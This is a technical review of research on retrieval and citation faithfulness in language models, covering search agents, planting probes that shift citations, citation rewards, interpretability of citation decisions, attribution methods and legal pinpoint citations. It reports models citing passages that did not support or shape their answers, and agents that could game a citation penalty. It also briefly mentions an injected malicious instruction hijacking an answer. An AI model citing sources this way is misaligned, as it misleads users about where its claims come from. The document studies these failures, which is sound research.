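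Length can also mislead rerankers. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports a test with over 4,000 cases in which the right document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. A reranker based on GPT-4 scored the right document higher in 67% of them. In the rest, it generally preferred the long irrelevant document, whereas the dense retrievers preferred short ones. The test deliberately used extreme cases, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

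### What changes when an agent does the searching

Word matching has worked well for search agents. For *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about scientific papers and gave an agent called DR Tulu one of three retrievers to search nearly 200,000 papers. Half the questions describe a single paper that the agent must identify. The others ask for background reading and have several correct papers. The table shows the results when each search returned ten papers.

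| Retriever | Single paper identified | Background papers found (weighted by relevance) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B (dense) | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR-8B (dense) | 49.3% | 26.2% |

ReasonIR did best in Fayyaz's combined test and worst here, so resistance to foils doesn't predict how useful a retriever will be to an agent. Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead mainly to the agent's keyword queries, since the dense retrievers had trained on natural language. That can't be the full explanation, because BM25 also led on the single-paper questions when a second agent wrote natural-language queries (35.0% against 17.5% and 12.9%). The papers also averaged about 13,000 word-pieces, which is a lot to compress into one vector.

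The questions probably also favored BM25. Many describe the target paper by naming works it cites, and those titles appear word for word in its reference list. When the researchers removed these clues, accuracy fell by a quarter with BM25 and by 16% with ReasonIR. So BM25 was finding some papers by their references, much as bibliographic coupling does.

BM25's settings matter a lot for long documents. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, replaced the defaults of k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 with 25 and 1. This raised a GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 64% to 82%. They chose the values using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

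With these values, a word that appears three times in a document of average length counts 2.8 times as much as one that appears once, and a document twice as long needs twice as many mentions for the same score. The formula then comes close to measuring how densely the query's words occur, and they occur very densely in the foil about *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The values worked anyway, presumably because real collections contain few such foils and because the agent could read the results and reject the bad ones.

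Across all 830 questions, an agent running on GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% correctly with the same settings. Its searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence. This is less impressive than it sounds because each search could return 1,000 documents and the agent searched 13.5 times per question, so the results could include up to 13% of the collection. That left most of the selection to the language model rather than the retriever. The agent saw excerpts from only 73.6% of the evidence documents, and opened or cited 58.9%.

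Agents can also search for an answer they expect. Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes put a candidate answer they remembered into their search queries. When GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a candidate that didn't fit and return to the question's clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the wrong candidate.

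## Moving a citation by planting a few words

After a search adds passages to the prompt, the language model chooses which ones to cite. To test whether its choice depends on support or on matching words, researchers can copy a few words from the answer into a passage that doesn't support the answer. If the model then cites that passage, its choice depended at least partly on the matching words.

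### The probe and its first results

Wallat and colleagues designed this test. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short span that carries a citation and add it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that span.

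In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, straight after an unfinished sentence from the speech. On the second run, the model cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. It answered 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. BM25 retrieved 30 passages for each question, a reranker reordered them, and the model received the top five. Cohere's prompt template instructed it to list the relevant passages, list those it would cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer with citations. The template may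 itself encourage post-rationalization, because the model has a finished answer before it places any citation.

The researchers planted words in three kinds of passages. The percentages below are shares of the reruns in which the original statement appeared again.

| Passage that received the words | Reruns | Statement appeared again | Model cited the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
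| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues discarded the other reruns, about a third of the total, because they couldn't compare citations for a statement that had disappeared. If we instead count those reruns as failures, the rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%.

The conclusion's wording, "up to 57% of insertions", is more accurate than the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment measures how often planted words attract a citation, and the model's original citations could have been sound even where this happened.

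### What the published version added

The probe and the same three rates first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues). The preprint applied the definition of a faithful citation to the cited words, while the published 2025 version applies it to the full claim. The change matters because Command R+ attaches citations to spans with a median length of four word-pieces, and a passage can contain "Carl Weathers" without supporting the claim that he played Apollo Creed.

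The published version also adds a check on whether the planted passages were really irrelevant. The researchers took the cases in which the model had cited a planted passage, gave it that passage alone, and asked the question again. It produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of passage. When they gave it all the passages it had originally cited for the statement, it did so in 30% to 41%. (The text puts the upper figure at 43%, but the counts give 41%.)

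They expected the planted passages to yield almost nothing, and they conclude that most don't contain the claim. That is probably right, but the check has no baseline. Command R+ can produce many of these answers from memory, so it might have produced some of the statements from the same passages before the words were planted, or with no passage at all. If it would have produced them about 15% of the time anyway, the planted words added nothing. If it would almost never have produced them, the words gave it a usable hint, and citing the passage was less unreasonable than it seems.

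### Running the probe without the plant

Altering a prompt can change a model's citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated the probe in September 2026 with a control, the same prompt without the planted words. They define the attributable rate as

Attr = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted).

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it five passages per question. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the run of four consecutive words with the most letters and added it to the end of another passage. After the model answered again, they found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original one and checked which passage it cited.

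The main example is a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage summarizing the plot of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The control has a very different value for each kind of passage:

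| Passage that receives the words | How often the model cites it without them |
|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited | 0% |
| From another question, in place of an uncited passage | 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases) |
| Already cited for another sentence | 100%, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts |

The zero and the 100% follow from the design, so only the middle value needed new runs. Removing the words restores the original prompt. Because the researchers had the model always pick the most probable next word, it then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The 100% comes from passages that the researchers chose because they were already cited.

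The table below shows the main measure, the results for passages that were retrieved but not cited. The last column gives the attributable rate when the words were planted in a passage from another question.

| Dataset | Citations that followed the plant | Attributable rate (95% interval) | Rate with a random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8% |
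| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan put their rate of unfaithful citations at about one in seven, but the combined counts, 145 of 1,123, are closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. The researchers can't tell which difference explains its much lower rate, so a rate from a single dataset isn't a fixed property of a model.

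### Which of the original figures hold up

The missing control matters little for the 57% for relevant but uncited passages. Command R+ had not cited these passages before the words were planted, so the control rate is zero if the model always answers the same prompt the same way. The 12% for random passages did need a measured control. Khan and Bhuyan's control rate of 0.2% comes from another model, but the rate for Command R+ would have to be many times higher to change the result much.

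The 55% for passages already cited elsewhere is the doubtful figure, because its meaning depends on what Wallat and colleagues counted. If they counted any citation of the planted passage anywhere in the answer, the control would be close to 100% and the 55% would be meaningless. Khan and Bhuyan's model cited such passages somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases after planting, which is 10 to 21 points below the control. Without the control, those rates would misleadingly suggest widespread post-rationalization.

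Wallat and colleagues describe their last step as checking whether the model cites the planted passage for the selected statement. If they counted only those citations, the control would be near zero and the 55% would stand. The Qwen results are consistent with this. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching sentence, already-cited passages had attributable rates of 11% to 20%, with a control of zero or nearly zero. On Natural Questions, the rate was 13.0% for already-cited passages and 14.0% for uncited ones. Wallat's corresponding rates, 55% and 57%, are also close.

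Command R+ followed the plant four times as often as Qwen on Natural Questions, and the control doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement. It could add the Nixon passage and keep its two original citations, while Qwen had to give up the passage about Ledger to cite the cartoon. The planted words also made up the whole span that Command R+ had cited, but only part of Qwen's sentence. And Wallat and colleagues left out the reruns in which the statement had disappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

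### Do rewards for correct answers improve citations?

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. In one common form, a program grants the reward if the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether such training also makes citations more faithful. They compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The table gives the attributable rate for retrieved but uncited passages.

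| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward. An agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one, so training does not push the model to change how it cites.

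The researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which is large for rates this low. A seven-point drop would halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions and is impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate is only 2.9%. The 95% interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse, so the training might have nearly halved the rate. The experiment rules out a large improvement across the board, but not a moderate one that a developer might still care about.

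R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8, p = 0.002 after correction for three comparisons). That difference would still be significant after correction for all twelve comparisons. However, R-Search wasn't significantly worse on any dataset when the planted words went into random passages, or when a citation anywhere in the answer counted. It also declined to answer less often than the other models and followed the citation format more often on RAGTruth, so its citations come from a somewhat different set of questions.

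Two features of the design limit what the comparison shows about reinforcement learning. First, the researchers switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the evidence equal but gave the agents an unfamiliar task, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Second, the agents had both practiced on search tasks and received rewards for them. Adding a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would separate the effect of the practice from that of the rewards.

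### Penalizing citations that follow the plant

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the probe to the training reward. After the agent answers, the training program would plant a span of the answer in an uncited passage, run the agent again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. They call this an attribution-consistency penalty. It needs no second model to judge the citations, but the agent has to generate an extra answer each time.

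They did not train an agent this way, and an agent could probably avoid the penalty without learning to check its sources. The planted words always form a fragment at the end of a passage, so the agent could learn to ignore trailing fragments. It could also learn to cite the top-ranked passage whatever the passages contain. Training would therefore need cases in which the citation should move, which an agent that cited by habit would fail. For example, the program could delete the evidence from the original passage and put it in another.

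Other researchers have already included citations in the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward in which a language model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The reward also deducts points for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise earn full marks by citing everything it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines a reward for the right answer with one for complete reasoning grounded in connected evidence. These rewards address whether the sources support the answer, so an agent that answered from memory and then found a supporting document could still earn them in full.

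*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closer to rewarding use of the evidence, since it rewards an agent when its written reasoning agrees with its search results. But this reward has a similar gap, because written reasoning can agree with a document that had no influence on the answer. The planting penalty's main advantage over the other three is that it changes the documents themselves, but it tests only how the agent picks a citation.

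### What a moved citation shows

The experiment doesn't show that the model's answer in the Heath Ledger example came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model knew the answer, and it may have, but it could also have read the answer in the passage about Ledger, written the sentence, and then chosen a passage number by looking for the words it had just written. The probe tests how a model picks its citations, regardless of where its answers come from, so a model that always picked them this way would often fail even if every answer came from the passages. A model that answered everything from memory but carefully checked which passage supported each sentence would pass.

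The swap test by Abbas and colleagues checks more directly where an answer comes from, by replacing dates in the passages with false ones. One of their models was the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without any passages, it could produce the correct value for 220 of the 425 claims they classified, but for 191 of those 220, it reported the false value when the passages contained it. So this model usually takes its answer from the passages even when it could produce the correct one without them. Overall, 8.2% of its claims came from memory, or 4.6% when the false dates were close to the true ones. These rates come from different questions and cover mostly dates, so they can't be subtracted from the planting rates, but they make it doubtful that memory explains most of the moved citations.

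Abbas and colleagues also found that their test could mislabel answers. At first they replaced the dates in the text of the passages but not in the titles, so a model could read the true date in a title and appear to be remembering it. Correcting this lowered the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A second difficulty is that the planted passage may now partly support the claim. The cartoon summary already mentions the Joker, and with the planted words it ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". A reader who knew nothing about Batman might take it as evidence that Ledger plays the Joker. The prompt also told the model to use only the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could have cited the planted passage because it was following this instruction, and that they haven't checked a sample by hand to see how often this explains the citation. The problem may be worst on Natural Questions,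 where all five passages came from a single document for 37% of the questions.

The random passages give a rough idea of how much partial support matters. A passage from an unrelated question is unlikely to mention the Joker, so it offers little support for the claim beyond the four planted words. Qwen's attributable rate with random passages was still about three quarters of its main rate on Natural Questions and RAGTruth, and about half on QAMPARI and HAGRID. Matching words alone therefore seem to account for at least half of Qwen's moved citations, and topic or partial support may account for the rest. Command R+'s rate fell much more, from 57% to 12%. Some of that drop may be due to the template, which asked the model to judge relevance first. An unrelated passage, such as a speech by Nixon, had to pass a relevance filter that the other passages had already passed.

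To test whether a model matches words or checks support, researchers could plant "Heath Ledger doesn't play the Joker", which has the right words but contradicts the claim, or a paraphrase that supports the claim in entirely different words. The contradiction should attract more citations than the paraphrase if the model matches words, and fewer if it checks support. Adding four unrelated words to the end of a passage would show whether an odd ending alone attracts citations. Moving the planted words within the passage would show whether their position matters, which Khan and Bhuyan list as an open question.

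Evidence from inside a model also points to word matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that citation decisions in Llama-3.1-8B relied heavily on matching names.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and, after they had answered a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, asked whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. The models typically named the document if it stated that the capital was Paris, and their own knowledge if it was about something else, such as melting snow.

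The researchers then changed the document after the model answered but before they asked about its source. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document now had one stating that the capital was Paris. If the model identified its source by looking for text that matched its answer, it should have switched to naming the document. None of the four models ever did, even though they could quote the new document when asked.

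In this simple setting, then, the models didn't rationalize after the fact in the way the planting probe is meant to detect. But Afendulev and colleagues don't establish that the reports are accurate. A model may retain only that a relevant document was available when it answered, not whether it used the document. For example, it might name a document as its source for the capital of France even if it ignored the document and answered from its training.

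### Evidence from newer models

Neither planting study included a frontier model. Command R+ and Qwen2.5-7B are both far behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for those models. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a fragment doesn't support a claim, but it can also answer more questions without reading the sources.

The closest test of word matching on larger commercial models is *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026), from the software company Sprinklr. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.2, two versions of a product review with invented brand names. The versions had the same facts and nearly the same length, but one lacked key words from the question. All six tended to make the version with those words their first citation. The estimated odds of this ranged from 6 to 1 to 40 to 1. GPT-5.2 had the highest odds, which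 means it would cite that version first about 98% of the time in a typical case.

So newer models still respond to shared wording when two sources are otherwise alike. Breaking a tie this way is harmless if both sources support the answer. The planting probe is a harder test because the original passage supports the claim and the planted one usually doesn't. A model could easily favor shared wording between similar sources and still cite the original passage in the planting probe.

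Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scientific questions, each with ten documents, some of them irrelevant. Of the documents GPT-5.5 cited, 90% were on the organizers' list of relevant ones, as were all of those Claude cited. But a judge model found that the cited documents supported only 42% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of those in Claude's. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mainly from memory.

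They measured support, so that conclusion goes beyond their data. The judge also found that all ten documents together supported only 56% of GPT-5.5's claims and 55% of Claude's. Claude's low score therefore has little to do with citing the wrong document, since citing the others would hardly have helped. Some of the unsupported claims may well have come from memory, but others could be inferences from several documents, which the prompt encouraged, or claims the judge wrongly marked as unsupported. The test had only 47 questions and a single judge that nobody had checked against human ratings. It does show how a model can cite sources that are on topic but don't support its claims.

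Anyone who runs the planting probe on a current commercial model will need a different control. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4 identical prompts twice, including all the search results, and its decision whether to cite a particular page changed in 15% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan's baseline of zero wouldn't hold here because it depends on getting the same answer every time, and a passage could gain a citation on the second run with nothing planted in it. The 15% isn't the right control either, because it includes lost citations as well as new ones, and the pages mostly did support the answer. Researchers would have to run each prompt several times with the planted words and several times without them, then subtract the citation rate without them from the rate with them.

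## What happens inside a model when it decides to cite

The planting experiments show that a few words can change what a model cites, but not what the model computes in the process. Van Dort and Heuss investigated this by examining the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They concluded that its decision to cite relies heavily on matching names, as many search components do when they rank results.

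### Swapping activity between two runs

Llama-3.1-8B passes text through 32 layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word-piece, and every layer updates that list in two steps. First, 32 attention heads copy information from earlier word-pieces to later ones. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each word-piece separately. Researchers think MLPs supply much of what a model retains from training. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next word-piece.

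Van Dort and Heuss gave the model one short document and one question at a time. In their example, they supplied the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for Uganda's capital. They instructed the model to add a bracketed number if it used the document, and to answer from its own knowledge without one if the document was irrelevant. After writing "Kampala", the model can open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured its preference for citing by subtracting the period's logit from the bracket's.

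They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an unrelated one, called a distractor. For the analysis, they kept questions where the model clearly preferred the bracket in the first run and the period in the second. They then used activation patching, which means copying the output of one component, such as a single head, from one run into the other and letting the model continue. The score for a patch is

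(patched − distractor) / (supporting − distractor),

where each term is the model's preference for citing in that run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the supporting document and −6 with the distractor, a gap of 10. If copying a head's output from the supporting run into the distractor run raises the preference from −6 to −4, the score is 2/10, so this head alone restores 20% of the gap. If copying in the other direction lowers the preference in the supporting run from 4 to −2, the score is 4/10, so the patch has removed 60% of the gap.

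### From a repeated name to a citation

Van Dort and Heuss describe a three-stage process. It starts in the early layers, where the first MLP layer processes "Uganda" in the document and the model passes the result on to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, but the activity at "Uganda" can differ because the numbers for a word can include information from anything before it, including the document. Swapping the activity at this one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The researchers interpret the activity as a marker that the name has already appeared.

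Many heads and MLP layers in the middle of the model, between layers 10 and 20, contribute. The clearest case is head 8 in layer 15 (L15H8). Replacing its output with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the gap in the model's preference, though this figure doesn't measure the change in its citations. Patches in the other direction had much less effect, with single heads typically restoring 10% to 30% of the gap.

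Van Dort and Heuss infer from this asymmetry that the middle layers check several conditions that must all hold. If citing requires both A and B, breaking either one prevents it, but restoring A doesn't help while B still fails. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same pattern in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, but they also note that patches that break a behavior tend to have large effects and patches that restore it small ones, so the asymmetry is only weak evidence for joint conditions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that if there are such conditions, restoring components one at a time can miss some of them.

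In the late layers, the signals combine at the answer, where components such as the MLP in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24 raise the bracket's logit relative to the period's. The score uses only the difference between the two logits, so it can't show whether a component promotes citing or discourages ending the sentence.

### Matching names or checking support

The conclusion about name matching depends on how the distractors were chosen. Van Dort and Heuss drew them at random from facts with the same kind of relation and names of similar length. They describe no condition in which the document kept the right name but omitted the answer. The table shows two kinds of document they used and two that would have distinguished between the explanations. Only the first example comes from their paper.

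| Document | Names Uganda | Supports the answer | Used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | yes | yes | yes |
| Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. | no | no | yes |
| Uganda lies on the equator. | yes | no | no |
| Kampala is the capital of the country nicknamed the Pearl of Africa. | no | yes | no |

A model that matched names and one that checked support would both cite the first document but not the second. They would differ on the third, and probably on the fourth if the model knew the nickname.

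Patching can't make up for the missing documents, because it detects only components that respond to a difference between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activity between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds components that deal with the person but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. Similarly, if both documents state a capital, a component that checks for a capital would behave the same way in both runs. If the model checked both the name and the relation, patching would reveal only the name check. A proper test of support also has to include the name, since a document about Kenya's capital doesn't support a claim about Uganda's.

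The marker on "Uganda" is ambiguous too. The name comes at the end of the question, so by then the model has processed the document and nearly all of the question. The activity there could record that the document answers the question, not just that the name has appeared before. A simple match is more plausible if the effect arises in the earliest layers, because little information has been combined by that point.

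Van Dort and Heuss also argue that if the model cited faithfully, its internal representation of the answer should strongly influence the citation. That representation wasn't among the most decisive influences, so they suggest that the model may produce citations by a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. But a model could identify the document as relevant while processing the question, and use that result both to answer and to cite. The citation would then be faithful even though the word "Kampala" had little effect on it. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. Abbas and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as finding that the two processes run in parallel.

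Abbas and colleagues also ran their date swaps on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These swaps come closer to the missing condition because the altered passages were still about the right subject. Llama attached a citation in 66 of the 70 cases where it gave the true date instead of the one in the passages, and in 362 of the 371 cases where it gave the date from the passages. So it often cited passages on the right subject that contradicted its answer. This is consistent with name matching, but Llama cited nearly everything in that experiment, perhaps because the prompt included worked examples with citations. Van Dort and Heuss's prompt would be a better test, because it allows the model not to cite, if they added documents like the third one in the table.

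### Turning citations up and down

To check that they had found the right components, van Dort and Heuss multiplied the components' outputs by a constant. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. A factor of 0.6, applied to components whose disruption had made the model cite less, removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. With only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

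These components influence whether the model cites, but adjusting them doesn't make it better at telling good citations from bad ones. Across the full set of questions, increasing their output produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and reducing it lowered both. The components therefore seem to work partly as a general control on how readily the model cites. Scaling their output by a factor of 1.1, close to the original setting, gave the best balance.

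The same components also affected citations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. Van Dort and Heuss counted a response as correctly cited only if it cited every required document and no others. With a factor of 1.2, the share of correctly cited responses rose, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a factor of 1.3, the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808.

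Some of this gain may reflect a change in format. The model sometimes wrote phrases such as "from Document 1", which the scoring didn't count, and the adjustment may have made it use brackets more often. The share of correct answers also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64. If the components only added citations, the answers shouldn't have improved, so some components may also help the model use the documents. That would be evidence against a separate citation process.

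The main experiments included only one document at a time, so they tested whether the model cites, not which source it chooses. The planting probe and *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) both examine the choice of source. In *FACTUM*, the same Llama model wrote reports from up to 15 documents while the researchers recorded its internal activity at each source number. A larger model judged 107 of the 572 citations to be wrong. The MLP layers tended to make larger changes to the model's running list of numbers when a citation was correct, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as the model confirming the source against its memory. If so, what the model already knows may help it cite correctly. But this is a correlation, and MLP layers do more than recall facts. In van Dort and Heuss's account, one of them processes the name in the document.

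### Tracing an answer to the text behind it

Another group of methods ignores the model's citations and measures which parts of the prompt affected its answer. Researchers can then compare the result with the source the model cited. In *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences and delete each one with probability one half.
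2. Calculate the probability p that the model gives to its original answer with the remaining text.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit the equation

log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence remained and 0 if it didn't, and likewise for the others. The fitted weight w₁ is the first sentence's score, and b is a constant. Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so the method favors solutions in which most weights are zero. This is why 32 runs were enough for one text of 98 sentences.

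Deleting the sentences that ContextCite scored highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those chosen by attention or by similarity in meaning. When the text contained a malicious instruction that took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time and compare the model's probabilities for all possible next word-pieces before and after. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M,

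JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 bits if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. The score for a sentence is the sum of these values over every word-piece in the answer.

In one example, a model answers that a mosquito has two wings, and a sentence in the text mentions "a pair of wings". Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 with that sentence and 0.5 without it, and "four" gets the remaining probability in both cases. The divergence is then about 0.15 bits. If the model learned the fact in training, removing the sentence might lower the probability of "two" only to 0.85, and the divergence would be about 0.004 bits.

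Li and colleagues report that their method identified the sentence labeled as evidence in the dataset about 10.7% more accurately, on average, than rival methods. That sentence may not be the one the model used. Their method needs a separate run for every sentence, so ContextCite with 32 runs takes less computation for long texts.

A high score from either method is good evidence that a passage affected the answer, but not that it supports the answer, since a model can misread a passage. A low score is harder to interpret. If two passages state the same fact, deleting one may change little because the other remains. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in long documents. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence if every score is below 0.02 bits, but duplicate passages could also produce scores that low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that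 a statement may also have no high-scoring source if it follows from an earlier one, as when a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34.

Low scores also don't reliably identify answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this on claims they had already classified by swapping dates, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. A version of the Jensen-Shannon method that removed all the passages at once and scored only the disputed date averaged 0.79 across six models. But this version mostly detects whether the model could have produced the date from memory, not whether it did. On only the dates that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages, a nearly equivalent method scored 0.65.

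Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some passages and then gave them a mix of those passages and new ones. ContextCite and three other methods performed close to chance at telling the two apart. A model can learn a passage in training and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the methods failed. A clearer problem is that three of the four methods tended to give lower scores after the training. A low score may therefore mean only that the model already knew what the passage says.

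Examining the model's internal activity doesn't avoid these problems. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested classifiers that use this activity to predict whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the supplied text. They all did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, so they too may have relied partly on matching words.

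Li and colleagues also applied their measure to individual attention heads and MLP layers, to find those whose output changed most when they deleted the key sentence. Researchers could use this method to find the components behind Llama's answers, and activation patching to find those behind its citations on the same prompts. If disabling the answer components left the citation unchanged, and disabling the citation components left the answer unchanged, that would be good evidence for separate processes. If the same components mattered for both, the model might be citing documents because it had used them.

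## Legal citations to the wrong page of the right case

A model that chooses sources partly by matching names may make the same mistake when it checks citations. US legal writing is a good place to test this because lawyers cite an exact page. A researcher can change the page number so that the citation still names the right case but no longer supports the claim.

### Why lawyers cite a page

A lawyer who relies on *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a federal case from 2003, might cite it as "217 F.R.D. 309, 322". The opinion begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a published series, and the statement that supports the lawyer's claim is on page 322. Lawyers call the second page number a pinpoint page, or pincite. An opinion can be long and settle several questions, so a judge checking a claim needs to know where to look. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a federal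 court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations without a pinpoint page.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from two public collections, one of court opinions and one of briefs, which are lawyers' written arguments to a court. He used a model to sort the citations by purpose and kept the 70% or so that offer a case as direct support for a legal claim. He treated these as valid, then made wrong versions of them in three ways:

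- **Easy:** replace the case with one from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** replace it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The collection of briefs lacked the text needed for this.
- **Hard:** keep the case and change only the pinpoint page.

The hard version keeps the topic nearly constant, because the new page comes from the same case and often discusses the same statute. It only works for citations with a pinpoint page, and before the sorting the opinions had 1,074 of these and the briefs had 145. A rate near 70% for the briefs is therefore uncertain by at least seven points either way.

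Each model received the passage with one citation marked. If the citation had a pinpoint page, the model also received the text of that page and nothing else from the case. It then had to determine whether the citation supported the claim and explain why.

### What the models caught

Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught 37% to 61% of the hard errors in opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

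He then tried a stricter prompt that told the model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, and to judge that page rather than the whole case. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows the results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | With stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged | With stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
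| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 66.3% | 15.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
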